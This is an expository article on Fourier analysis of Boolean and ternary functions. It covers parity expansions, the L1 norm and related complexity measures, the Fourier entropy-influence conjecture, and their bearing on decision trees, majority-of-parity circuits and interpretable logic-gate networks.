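# Fourier analysis of Boolean and ternary functions as a measure of complexity and an aid to reading learned logic gates

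## Logic gates and their Fourier expansion

A Boolean function has inputs and an output that each take one of two values, True or False. AND and OR are Boolean functions, and so is the behaviour of any digital circuit with a single output wire and no memory. Fourier analysis expresses a Boolean function as a weighted sum of simpler functions, each a product of some of the inputs. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and together they determine the function.

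Theorists have long measured a function's complexity by the sizes of these coefficients and the number that are nonzero. Since 2025, machine-learning researchers have used the same quantities to train networks of logic gates, and some hold that a gate with few nonzero coefficients is easier for people to interpret. Part of that work concerns ternary functions, which have a third truth value, Unknown, between True and False. The two-valued case comes first because the ternary case builds on it.

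### Truth tables, gates and circuits

A truth table lists a function's output for every combination of inputs. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations, so the table for AND of two inputs has four rows. The output is True in the row where both inputs are True, and False in the other three. The output in each row can be either True or False, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs: 16 for two inputs, 256 for three, and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six.

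A logic gate computes a Boolean function of a few inputs, usually one or two. A circuit computes larger functions by feeding the outputs of some gates into others, without loops. The size of a circuit is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

Take exclusive or (XOR), which is True when exactly one of its two inputs is True. With only AND, OR and NOT to hand, one can build it as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). This circuit has size four. Its depth is three, because the longest path runs through an AND, then the NOT, then the final AND. (Some authors leave NOT gates out of the count, which would make it size three and depth two.)

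Size and depth are properties of a circuit, and many circuits can compute the same function. The majority function of three inputs is True when at least two of them are. One circuit for it is (x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z), which takes five two-input gates. Another is (x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y)), which takes four. Both circuits have the same Fourier expansion because they have the same truth table, and the expansion depends only on the truth table.

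### Parity functions

To do algebra on logic gates, we represent True as +1 and False as −1, so NOT is a change of sign. Much of the literature uses the opposite coding. Switching between the two flips the sign of every coefficient whose term multiplies an even number of inputs, including the constant term, and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

A parity function is the product of a chosen set S of ±1 inputs, usually written χ_S(x). The empty set gives the constant 1, so two inputs x and y have four parity functions: 1, x, y and xy. They are called parity functions because the product is +1 when the number of False inputs in S is even and −1 when it is odd. The product xy is +1 exactly when x and y agree, so it is the XNOR gate. XOR is its negation, −xy, which is a single term, whereas building XOR from AND, OR and NOT took four gates.

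The parity functions are one of many sets of functions that could serve as building blocks. According to de Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, they appeal to computer scientists because each one is itself a simple computation. They are also orthonormal, which makes the method convenient in most of the ways that it is.

The inner product of two functions f and g is defined here as the average of f(x)g(x) over all 2^n input combinations, or equivalently the expected value of f(x)g(x) when every input is an independent fair coin flip. A set of functions is orthonormal if each has inner product 1 with itself and 0 with every other.

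The first half holds for parity functions because the square of ±1 is 1. For the second half, the product of two different parity functions is another parity function, over the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because any input in both sets appears squared and drops out. For example, the product of x and xy is y. A fair coin flip with values ±1 has average 0, and the average of a product of independent flips is the product of their averages, so the resulting parity function also has average 0.

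Orthogonality requires each input to be True half the time. If x were True three quarters of the time, its average would be 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and x would no longer be orthogonal to the constant function 1. Coefficients in this basis describe a function on uniformly random inputs, and the inputs to a circuit in use may be distributed quite differently.

### The expansion and its coefficients

The central theorem is that every Boolean function f of n inputs has exactly one expansion of the form

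f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · ∏_{i∈S} x_i

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S of inputs. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S, and the formula for it is

f̂(S) = average over all x of f(x) · ∏_{i∈S} x_i.

O'Donnell's proof in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* is constructive. Each row of the truth table has a polynomial that equals 1 on that row and 0 on all the others. For the row where x and y are both True, it is (1 + x)/2 · (1 + y)/2. Multiplying each polynomial by the function's output on its row, adding the results, and expanding the brackets gives a weighted sum of parity functions, because no input ever appears squared.

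The expansion is unique. A truth table is a list of 2^n numbers, so it is a point in 2^n-dimensional space, and the 2^n parity functions are mutually perpendicular directions in that space. Multiplying both sides of the expansion by χ_S and averaging over all inputs gives the coefficient formula, because orthonormality removes every term on the right except f̂(S).

The product f(x)χ_S(x) is +1 where f and the parity function χ_S agree and −1 where they differ, so its average, f̂(S), is the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. A coefficient of 1 means that f is that parity function, −1 means that f is its negation, and 0 means that they agree on exactly half of the inputs.

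AND shows the whole calculation at a size where one can check it by hand:

| Inputs | xy | AND | AND · x | AND · y | AND · xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both True | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only x True | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only y True | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neither True | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row holds the four coefficients, so

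AND(x, y) = −1/2 + x/2 + y/2 + xy/2.

With both inputs True, the right-hand side is −1/2 + 3/2 = +1. With x True and y False, it is −1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1. Both values match AND. The constant −1/2 is negative because AND is False more often than True, and the coefficient on x is 1/2 because AND agrees with x on three of the four rows.

XOR has a very different expansion, with only one term. Its outputs on the same four rows are −1, +1, +1, −1. They average 0, and still average 0 when multiplied by x or by y, because XOR matches each input on only two of the four rows. Multiplied by xy, they are all −1, so the expansion is XOR(x, y) = −xy.

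### The sixteen two-input gates

The same arithmetic works for every two-input gate. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) lists all sixteen with True as −1, but the table below uses +1. Its second column gives the outputs in the order of the rows above (both True, only x True, only y True, neither).

| Gate | Outputs | Constant | x | y | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
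| Always True | T T T T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always False | F F F F | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | T T F F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT x | F F T T | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | T F T F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT y | F T F T | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| XOR | F T T F | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| XNOR | T F F T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | T F F F | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| NAND (NOT of AND) | F T T T | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| OR | T T T F | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
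| NOR (NOT of OR) | F F F T | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x AND NOT y | F T F F | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| y AND NOT x | F F T F | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x implies y | T F T T | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| y implies x | T T F T | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Eight gates have one coefficient of ±1 and three zeros. The other eight have four coefficients of ±1/2. It follows from a short counting argument that no gate has two or three nonzero coefficients.

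Each coefficient is a sum of four numbers, all ±1, divided by four. If an odd number of them are −1, the sum is ±2 and the coefficient is ±1/2. If an even number are −1, the sum is 0 or ±4 and the coefficient is 0 or ±1. Multiplying a gate's outputs by a parity function flips the sign of either no rows or two rows, so it never changes whether the number of −1s is odd or even. A gate that is True on one or three rows therefore has ±1/2 for all four coefficients, and a gate that is True on none, two or four rows has only 0 and ±1.

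The eight gates in the lower half are AND and the gates made from it by negating one or both inputs, the output, or a combination of these. OR, for instance, is the negation of AND applied to NOT x and NOT y. NOT only changes the signs of coefficients, so their sizes are the same in all eight gates, as is any measure that ignores signs. For example, the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, is 2 for each of these gates and 1 for each gate in the upper half.

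### Parseval's identity

For any function with outputs ±1, the squares of the Fourier coefficients add up to 1:

Σ_S f̂(S)² = 1.

This is Parseval's identity. To prove it, note that f(x)² is always 1, so its average is 1. Then replace f by its expansion, multiply out, and average: by orthonormality the cross terms vanish and only the squares remain. For AND the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and for XOR it is (−1)² = 1. The majority function has eight possible terms but uses only four,

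Majority(x, y, z) = x/2 + y/2 + z/2 − xyz/2,

and again the squares add up to 1.

The square of a coefficient is its energy. Because the energies add up to 1, one can treat them as shares of the function. The energy of the constant term is the square of the average output, and the energies of the other terms add up to the variance. AND has an average output of −1/2, so a quarter of its energy is in the constant term and three quarters is in the terms that depend on x and y. Majority is True as often as it is False, so it has no constant term. Three quarters of its energy is in the single inputs and the remaining quarter in the product of all three.

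Parseval's identity also gives the exact price of leaving terms out. The University of Ottawa's *Great Algorithms Lecture 4* (2025) illustrates this with a function of six inputs, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆). With True as +1, its expansion begins

0.15625 + 0.28125 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆) + terms in two or more inputs.

The constant term has energy 0.024, so the best constant approximation has a mean squared error of 0.976, barely better than always guessing 0. Adding the six single-input terms raises the retained energy to 0.499 and lowers the error to 0.501. No other linear function has a lower mean squared error over the 64 possible inputs. Seven of the 64 coefficients therefore account for about half of the function's energy, and the rest is in products of two or more inputs.

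### Computing the coefficients quickly

Computing the coefficients directly from the formula takes about 2^(2n) steps, because each of the 2^n coefficients is an average over 2^n rows. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform computes the same coefficients in about n · 2^n steps by repeatedly halving the problem.

Fixing the last input of f gives two functions of the remaining inputs, f₊ when the last input is True and f₋ when it is False. For every set S that leaves out the last input, the coefficient of f on S is half the sum of the coefficients of f₊ and f₋ on S, and the coefficient of f on S together with the last input is half their difference. The two smaller functions split in the same way, down to functions of no inputs, which are single numbers.

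In practice this amounts to rounds of adding and subtracting. The four outputs of AND are 1, −1, −1 and −1. The first round pairs rows that differ only in y and takes each pair's sum and difference, which are 0 and 2 for the first pair and −2 and 0 for the second. The second round does the same with the two sums, giving −2 and 2, and with the two differences, giving 2 and 2. Dividing by four gives the coefficients, which are −1/2 for the constant and 1/2 each for x, y and xy. Each round takes four operations, so the total is eight, compared with about sixteen for the literal method.

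The fast method's advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. At twenty inputs it takes about 21 million steps, and the literal method takes about a trillion. Running the same rounds without the final division turns the coefficients back into a truth table. But the transform still has to go through the whole table, and no computer could store one for a hundred inputs. At that scale, one can still estimate particular coefficients, since each is an average and, as de Wolf explains, a sample of random inputs approximates it.

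### Where the method came from

The parity functions began in pure analysis. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Walsh functions*, J. L. Walsh introduced them in 1923 as functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that take only the values +1 and −1. In 1932 R. E. A. C. Paley noticed that they are all products of simpler two-valued functions, one for each binary digit, which is essentially the definition above. Work by N. Ya. Vilenkin in 1947 and N. J. Fine in 1949 then made the theory a special case of general harmonic analysis, which also includes ordinary Fourier series. Beauchamp points out in *Walsh Functions And Their Applications* that two-valued functions suit digital electronics. Complexity theorists came to the method later, and de Wolf wrote in 2008 that it had become one of their most important tools over the previous two decades. It appeals to them partly because functions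 whose coefficients are more spread out tend, in many settings, to be more complex, as Ada, Fawzi and Hatami (2018) describe in *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions*.

People who train logic gates adopted the Fourier expansion because it has few coefficients and these can change gradually during training. Gerlach and colleagues need four coefficients for a two-input gate and 64 for a six-input gate. An earlier method kept a weight for each possible gate, which meant 16 weights for two inputs and would mean about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Complexity theory also provides existing measures of simplicity based on the expansion, which researchers can build into training in the hope of getting gates that a person can read.

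## The L1 norm and the measures it is confused with

A Fourier expansion can be simple in more than one sense. It may have few terms, its terms may each multiply only a few inputs, or its coefficients may add up to a small total. A function that is simple in one of these senses can be complicated in another, so it matters which measure a claim about simplicity rests on. Five of them recur in the literature. For a function f of n inputs with outputs ±1, they are:

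- sparsity, the number of nonzero coefficients;
- the L1 norm, Σ_S |f̂(S)|, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients;
- degree, the largest number of inputs in any term with a nonzero coefficient;
- total influence, the expected number of inputs whose single flip would change the output, on a uniformly random input;
- spectral entropy, Σ_S f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²), where zero coefficients contribute nothing.

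Entropy measures how widely the energy spreads over the coefficients. The energies f̂(S)² add up to 1, so one can treat them as the probabilities of drawing each set S of inputs at random. The entropy is the uncertainty of that draw in bits. It is 0 if one coefficient holds all the energy and log₂ s if s coefficients share it equally.

Total influence is the average size of the set in the same draw:

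I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)².

This is because flipping input i changes the sign of only the terms that contain x_i. Half the difference between the old and new outputs is therefore the sum of those terms. This half-difference is ±1 if the flip changes the output and 0 otherwise, so its average square is the probability that the flip changes the output. By orthonormality, the average square is also the sum of the energies of the terms that contain x_i. Summing over all inputs counts the energy of each set S once for every input in S, or |S| times.

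The majority function of three inputs, x/2 + y/2 + z/2 − xyz/2, has sparsity 4, L1 norm 2, degree 3 and entropy 2 bits. Its total influence is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. Direct counting gives the same total, because each of the three inputs affects the output exactly when the other two differ, which happens half the time.

Sparsity, the L1 norm and entropy depend only on the sizes of the coefficients. Degree and total influence also depend on which terms the coefficients belong to, and most of the disagreements below come from this difference.

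### How large the L1 norm can be

If f has sparsity s, its L1 norm lies between 1 and √s. The proof takes two lines:

Σ|f̂(S)| ≥ Σ f̂(S)² = 1, because no coefficient is larger than 1 in size;

(Σ|f̂(S)|)² ≤ s · Σ f̂(S)² = s, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the s nonzero coefficients.

*Sub-linear Upper Bounds on Fourier dimension of Boolean Functions* (Sanyal, 2018) gives the same argument for the upper bound. Since there are 2^n coefficients, the L1 norm never exceeds 2^(n/2). It equals 1 only for a parity function or its negation, and it equals √s only when all the nonzero coefficients have the same size.

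The upper bound means that a very sparse function must have a small L1 norm, but some functions with a small L1 norm are not sparse, for example AND in the table below.

| Function | Sparsity | L1 norm | Degree | Total influence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of n inputs | 1 | 1 | n | n | 0 |
| AND of n inputs (n ≥ 2) | 2^n | 3 − 2^(2−n) | n | 2n/2^n | about 8n/2^n for large n |
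| Majority of three | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Majority of n inputs (n odd) | 2^(n−1) | exponential in n | n | about 0.8√n | of order √n |
| Multiplexer with k address inputs | 4^k | 2^k | k + 1 | 1 + k/2 | 2k |
| Inner product of n inputs (n even) | 2^n | 2^(n/2) | n | n/2 | n |
| Random function of n inputs | nearly 2^n | about 0.8 · 2^(n/2) | almost always n | about n/2 | about n − 1 |

Parity is a single Fourier term with coefficient 1, so its sparsity and L1 norm are 1 and its entropy is 0. That term multiplies all n inputs, so the degree is n. The total influence is also n, because flipping any input always flips the output.

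For AND, start from the function that is always False, which is the constant −1, and change one row of its truth table, the row where every input is True. The polynomial (1 + x₁)/2 · … · (1 + x_n)/2 equals 1 on that row and 0 elsewhere, so

AND(x) = −1 + 2 · (1 + x₁)/2 · … · (1 + x_n)/2.

Expanding the product gives all 2^n parity functions, each with coefficient 2^(1−n). The −1 outside the product changes only the constant term, which becomes −1 + 2^(1−n). The absolute values of the coefficients sum to (1 − 2^(1−n)) + (2^n − 1) · 2^(1−n) = 3 − 2^(2−n). An input affects the output only if the other n − 1 inputs are all True, which has probability 2^(1−n), so the total influence is n · 2^(1−n).

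The inner product function splits its n inputs into n/2 pairs and is True when an odd number of pairs have both inputs True. Up to a sign, it is the product of n/2 separate AND gates. Each gate has four coefficients of ±1/2, and because the gates share no inputs, multiplying them out never merges two terms. The result has 4^(n/2) = 2^n coefficients, all ±2^(−n/2). Their absolute values add up to 2^(n/2), the largest possible L1 norm. Every set of inputs has the same energy, so the entropy is n bits and the average size of a set is n/2.

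A multiplexer has k address inputs and 2^k data inputs, and it outputs whichever data input the address selects. Sanyal calls it the "address function". Each of its terms multiplies one data input by some of the address inputs, with a coefficient of ±2^(−k). In the random function, every row of the truth table is an independent coin flip. Each coefficient is then an average of 2^n coin flips, typically about 2^(−n/2) in size, so the L1 norm is about 80% of its maximum. Almost every Boolean function of many inputs therefore has an L1 norm this close to the maximum.

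### Small L1 norm, sparsity and degree

The AND of 20 inputs has more than a million nonzero coefficients, but its L1 norm is just below 3. Changing one row of a truth table with n inputs shifts each of the 2^n coefficients up or down by 2^(1−n). These shifts total 2 in absolute value, so the L1 norm changes by at most 2. The same change can raise the sparsity from 1 to 2^n, because sparsity counts every nonzero coefficient equally, whether it is 1/2 or one in a million.

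Sparsity and the L1 norm can rank functions in opposite orders. Majority of five has coefficients of 3/8 on each input, −1/8 on each of the ten products of three inputs, and 3/8 on the product of all five, so its sparsity is 16 and its L1 norm is 3.5. AND of five inputs has a sparsity of 32 but an L1 norm of 2.875.

A small L1 norm does guarantee that a few terms approximate the function well, a result Ada and colleagues credit to Kushilevitz and Mansour. Write L for the L1 norm and drop every coefficient smaller in absolute value than ε/L. The energy lost is at most ε/L times the sum of the absolute values, which is at most ε. Each remaining coefficient has absolute value at least ε/L, and these values total at most L, so at most L²/ε coefficients remain. For AND and ε = 0.01, that is fewer than 900 terms, however many inputs there are. AND of 20 inputs needs only the constant term, because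 the gate is almost always False. The constant is a good approximation on random inputs, but it gets wrong the one row where AND is True, which is all that distinguishes AND from a gate that always outputs False.

AND and majority are both symmetric functions, so their output depends only on how many inputs are True. Ada and colleagues found that the L1 norm of a symmetric function f depends on how far in from each extreme, no inputs True and all inputs True, one has to go before f is constant across the middle, either as it stands or when multiplied by the parity of all n inputs. Let r be the larger of the two distances. The norm stays bounded when r is 0 or 1, and for larger r its logarithm is r log(n/r), up to constant factors. AND changes only at one extreme, so its norm stays below 3. Majority changes in the middle, so r is about n/2 and the norm grows exponentially. It is 2 for three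 inputs, 3.5 for five, 6 for seven and about 10.4 for nine.

The L1 norm does not depend on degree. Parity of a hundred inputs has the same norm as a constant, although computing its output requires reading every input. Among two-input gates, XOR has norm 1, the same as a wire that copies one input, while AND has norm 2. XOR therefore ranks as the simpler gate, though the norm does not measure which gate people find simpler. Total influence ranks AND as simpler, with a value of 1 compared with 2 for XOR.

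Low degree, by contrast, limits every other measure in the table. Total influence is an average of set sizes, so it cannot exceed the degree d. The other limits follow from recoding True as 1 and False as 0, for both inputs and output, which gives the polynomial for f whole-number coefficients. Returning to ±1 replaces each input by (1 + x_i)/2, which introduces denominators of at most 2^d, and recoding the output multiplies by 2. Every Fourier coefficient of a non-constant function is then a multiple of 2^(1−d). Each nonzero coefficient has energy of at least 4^(1−d), so there are at most 4^(d−1) of them, and the L1 norm is at most 2^(d−1). The multiplexer reaches both limits. Little can be inferred from high degree alone, since AND has the highest possible degree but differs from a constant on only one row.

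### What determines sensitivity to input errors

Two gates can have the same L1 norm but differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their inputs. Among two-input gates, one that is always True, one that copies x, and XNOR all have norm 1. Flipping a randomly chosen input never changes the output of the first, changes the output of the copy half the time, and always changes the output of XNOR. *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses the L1 norm as a measure of gate complexity and can include a penalty on it in the training objective, but its claim that the norm "determines the gate's sensitivity to random input perturbations" is incorrect.

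The claim also fails for ternary gates, which are the paper's subject. In its ternary basis, the constant 1 and the input x are each a single term with coefficient 1, so they have the same L1 norm, even though the constant never changes and the copy of x changes whenever x does.

One can calculate the sensitivity exactly for Boolean functions. Suppose that noise flips each input independently with probability δ, turning x into y. The average of x_i y_i is (1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ. For a parity function over a set S the averages multiply, giving (1 − 2δ)^|S|, and products of two different parity functions average to 0. The average of f(x)f(y) is therefore Σ_S (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)². Since f(x)f(y) is −1 exactly when the noise has changed the output,

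P(output changes) = ½ − ½ Σ_S (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)².

This depends on how much energy the terms of each size contain. When δ is small, the formula reduces to about δ · I(f), so total influence determines sensitivity to rare errors. The table gives the exact probabilities for functions of 20 inputs when noise flips each input with probability 1%.

| Function of 20 inputs | L1 norm | Total influence | Chance that the output changes |
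|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single input | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Parity of all 20 | 1 | 20 | 16.6% |
| AND of all 20 | just below 3 | 0.00004 | 0.00003% |
| Multiplexer (4 address, 16 data) | 16 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Inner product | 1,024 | 10 | 9.1% |

The chance of a change rises with total influence in every case. The L1 norm does not order the functions by sensitivity, since parity has the lowest norm and the highest sensitivity.

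The same can happen to any function, because multiplying f by a parity function rearranges its coefficients without changing their sizes. The coefficient on S moves to the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of S and the parity's set. The entropy, sparsity and L1 norm therefore stay the same, and *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions* (Shmalo, 2026) uses this fact for the entropy. Influence does change. For an input i in the parity's set, if flipping i changed the output with probability p before the multiplication, it does so with probability 1 − p afterward. Multiplying AND of 20 inputs by the parity of all 20 therefore raises the total influence from almost 0 to almost 20, while the L1 norm stays just below 3.

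A large L1 norm does not imply high sensitivity either. For example, a function of 40 inputs could be True exactly when the first 20 are all True and the inner product of the other 20 is True. Its L1 norm is about 1,026, but its total influence is about 0.00003, because the first 20 inputs are all True in only about one case in a million, and otherwise the output is False whatever the other 20 are.

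### The entropy-influence conjecture

Entropy, like the L1 norm, depends only on the sizes of the coefficients, and the two are related by

entropy ≤ 2 log₂(L1 norm).

This bound follows from the concavity of the logarithm. If p is the energy of a coefficient, the entropy is twice the average of log₂(1/√p), weighted by p. By concavity, this is at most twice the logarithm of the weighted average of 1/√p. That average is Σ p/√p = Σ √p, which is the L1 norm. Inner product and the multiplexer reach equality. For AND of many inputs, the bound is about 3.2 bits, while the entropy is close to 0.

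One might expect no comparable link between entropy and total influence, since multiplying by a parity function changes one and not the other. But in the first table of example functions, the entropy is never more than about four times the total influence. The ratio is 0 for parity, 4/3 for majority of three and 2 for inner product, and it approaches 4 for AND and the multiplexer as they grow. Friedgut and Kalai conjectured in 1996 that some fixed number C works for every Boolean function, however many inputs it has:

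Σ_S f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²) ≤ C · Σ_S |S| f̂(S)².

The inequality cannot hold in the other direction, since parity has entropy 0 and total influence n. *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (González, MacManus and Pereyra, 2026) points out that the conjecture also fails for real-valued functions. The function (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n has n energies of 1/n, so its entropy is log₂ n, but its total influence is 1. Any proof therefore has to use the fact that the outputs are ±1. The conjecture isn't needed for a single small gate, because one can calculate the entropy and influence directly. AND of two inputs, for example, has entropy 2 and influence 1.

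If the conjecture holds, a function of many inputs with low sensitivity has most of its energy in a few coefficients. If f has entropy H, at most 2^(H/ε) coefficients are needed to hold all but ε of its energy. Coefficients with energy below 2^(−H/ε) each have log₂(1/energy) above H/ε, so if together they held more than ε of the energy, they would contribute more than H to the entropy. Under the conjecture, at most 2^(C·I/ε) coefficients would therefore be needed to hold all but ε of the energy of a function with total influence I.

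A weaker guarantee follows from a theorem of Friedgut, which Filmus and Minzer (2026) restate in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*. A function with total influence I agrees, on all but a fraction ε of inputs, with a second function that reads only 2^(O(I/ε)) of the inputs, where O hides a constant factor. Terms that multiply more than I/ε inputs hold at most ε of the energy, because I is the average term size, weighted by energy. That leaves 2^(O(I²/ε²)) coefficients, one for each way to choose up to I/ε of the inputs that the second function reads. The conjecture would remove the squares from the exponent.

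The difference matters for a DNF formula, which is an OR of ANDs whose inputs may be negated. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) states that a formula with t ANDs has total influence of at most about log t. For a fixed ε, Friedgut's theorem then limits the number of coefficients needed to t^(O(log t)), and the entropy-influence conjecture would reduce this to a polynomial in t. Mansour conjectured separately that a polynomial number is enough. Combined with an existing algorithm, his conjecture would give a polynomial-time method for learning polynomial-size DNF formulas from queries, even when no formula fits the data perfectly. The entropy-influence conjecture would also imply the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem, which states that any function of n inputs that is True about half the time has some input with influence of at least order (log n)/n.

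Paraashar and Saurabh still treat the conjecture as open in their November 2026 paper. The general bound that González and colleagues cite has an extra factor of log n, so it weakens as the number of inputs, n, grows. Hod's 2017 construction shows that any valid C must exceed 6.45, so AND is not the worst case.

Several papers in 2026 proved it for particular kinds of function. Shmalo's result, from October, covers every linear threshold function, with a constant below 8.937. A linear threshold function is True when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches some threshold, and AND, OR and majority are examples. The result extends to any Boolean function of m threshold functions, but the constant then grows like log m. This includes a DNF formula with t ANDs, since each AND is a threshold function, but the resulting bound on the formula's entropy is of order (log t)², and Mansour's conjecture would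 need log t.

Potapov (2026), in *On the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture for Boolean Plateaued Functions*, proved the inequality for functions whose nonzero coefficients all have the same size, such as parity, majority of three, the multiplexer and inner product. The best constant for this class is 4. For functions like inner product, in which all 2^n coefficients are nonzero and equal in size, the entropy is exactly twice the total influence. The class is easier to handle because the entropy is the logarithm of the sparsity, so the proof only has to show that the nonzero terms cannot all be products of too few inputs.

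González and colleagues approached the conjecture by induction on the number of inputs. Setting input m to True and then to False gives two smaller functions, and the total influence of f is the average of theirs plus the influence of input m. The conjecture would follow if the entropy of f exceeded the smaller functions' average entropy by no more than a constant times the influence of input m. They proved this step for some families of functions that split into parts with few shared inputs. It remains unproved for monotone functions in general, where changing an input from False to True never changes the output from True to False.

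Paraashar and Saurabh showed that the entropy of f is at most a constant times log(1 + L), where L is the smallest L1 norm of any real-valued function that stays within 1/3 of f on every input. L can be far smaller than the L1 norm of f. The bound holds for every Boolean function, but it does not involve total influence, so it does not settle the entropy-influence conjecture. Progress on related questions has been quick, partly with the help of AI. ChatGPT helped Potapov prove the main inequality, and Filmus and Minzer used ChatGPT 6 to extend results like Friedgut's theorem to inputs that are True less than half the time.

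## What the Fourier spectrum shows about circuits

The L1 norm and the other measures are the same for every circuit that computes a given function, but they can rule some circuits out. If every small circuit of a certain kind computes a function with a small L1 norm, then a function with a large L1 norm has no small circuit of that kind. Complexity theorists have proved limits like this for decision trees, votes over parities and circuits with a fixed number of layers, using a different property of the coefficients in each case. The L1 norm gives no such limit for circuits in general.

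### Decision trees

A decision tree reads inputs one at a time, and the value of each input determines which one to read next. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The size of the tree is the number of leaves, and its depth is the largest number of inputs read on any path. A tree for AND of n inputs reads them in order and outputs False as soon as it reads a False input, so it has n + 1 leaves and depth n. A multiplexer with k address inputs has a tree of depth only k + 1, which reads the address and then the one data input that the address selects.

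A parity decision tree can test the parity of any set of inputs at each step, while an ordinary decision tree reads a single input. Computing the parity of n inputs then takes one test and two leaves. An ordinary tree needs 2^n leaves, because every path has to read all n inputs.

A tree of either kind with s leaves computes a function whose L1 norm is at most s. Girish, Tal and Wu (2021), in *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees*, credit this bound to Kushilevitz and Mansour, who also introduced parity decision trees. To prove it, take a leaf at depth d. A combination of inputs reaches the leaf exactly when it passes d tests, and the i-th test requires some parity function χ_i to have a particular value b_i, either +1 or −1. The polynomial

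(1 + b₁χ₁)/2 · (1 + b₂χ₂)/2 · … · (1 + b_dχ_d)/2

equals 1 on the combinations that reach the leaf and 0 on all the others. Expanding it gives 2^d parity functions with coefficients of ±2^(−d). The absolute values add up to 1, and collecting like terms can only reduce the total. The function f is the sum of these polynomials over all the leaves, each multiplied by the ±1 output at its leaf. Each leaf therefore adds at most 1 to the L1 norm.

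The same expansion limits sparsity and degree. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and each leaf contributes at most 2^d terms, so the sparsity is at most 4^d. If every test reads a single input, each term is a product of at most d inputs, so the degree is at most d.

Any tree for the inner product of n inputs therefore has at least 2^(n/2) leaves, with or without parity tests, because the function's L1 norm is 2^(n/2). A function with a small norm can still need a large tree if parity tests aren't allowed. For example, parity has norm 1 but needs 2^n leaves in such a tree.

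The bound also fails for trees that use randomness. A randomised decision tree picks one of several trees at random and must give the right output with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If the trees are small, their average output is a real-valued function with a small L1 norm. But f only has to be near that average, and its norm can be much larger. Cheung, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Trace Norm of Boolean Matrices and its Applications*, proved an exponential separation between randomised depth and the L1 norm. Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025), in *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, describe the example in terms of approximation. The logarithm of the function's L1 norm is exponentially larger than the logarithm of the smallest L1 norm that a real-valued function can have while staying within 1/3 of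 it on every input.

### Majority votes over parities

Another simple kind of circuit feeds a layer of parity gates, some of them negated, into a single majority gate, which outputs whichever value most of them have. A small L1 norm guarantees a small circuit of this kind. Bruck and Smolensky proved this with a sampling argument.

Let L be the L1 norm of f. Draw a set S at random with probability |f̂(S)|/L, and use the parity function χ_S as a vote, negated if f̂(S) is negative. On any input x, the expected value of the vote is

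Σ_S (|f̂(S)|/L) · sign(f̂(S)) · χ_S(x) = f(x)/L.

So each vote is right with probability ½ + 1/(2L) on every input. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value. For m independent votes, it implies that the majority is wrong on a given input x with probability at most e^(−m/(2L²)). There are 2^n inputs, so the probability of an error on at least one of them is at most 2^n · e^(−m/(2L²)). This is below 1 once m exceeds 2 ln 2 · nL², or about 1.4nL². For some choice of that many votes, the majority is therefore right on every input.

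For AND of 20 inputs, L is just below 3 and about 250 parities are enough, out of more than a million with nonzero coefficients. Unlike the constant approximation in the previous section, the vote is right even on the one row where AND is True. Sampling does not give the smallest vote, since 39 votes can also compute this AND, one for each input and 19 that are always False. The True votes then outnumber the False ones only if all 20 inputs are True.

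If we average the sampled votes and multiply by L, instead of taking their majority, we get a sparse polynomial that is close to f on every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that approximating the AND of n inputs takes only about n² parities, compared with 2^n for the exact expansion. They trace the idea to Bruck and Smolensky's appendix.

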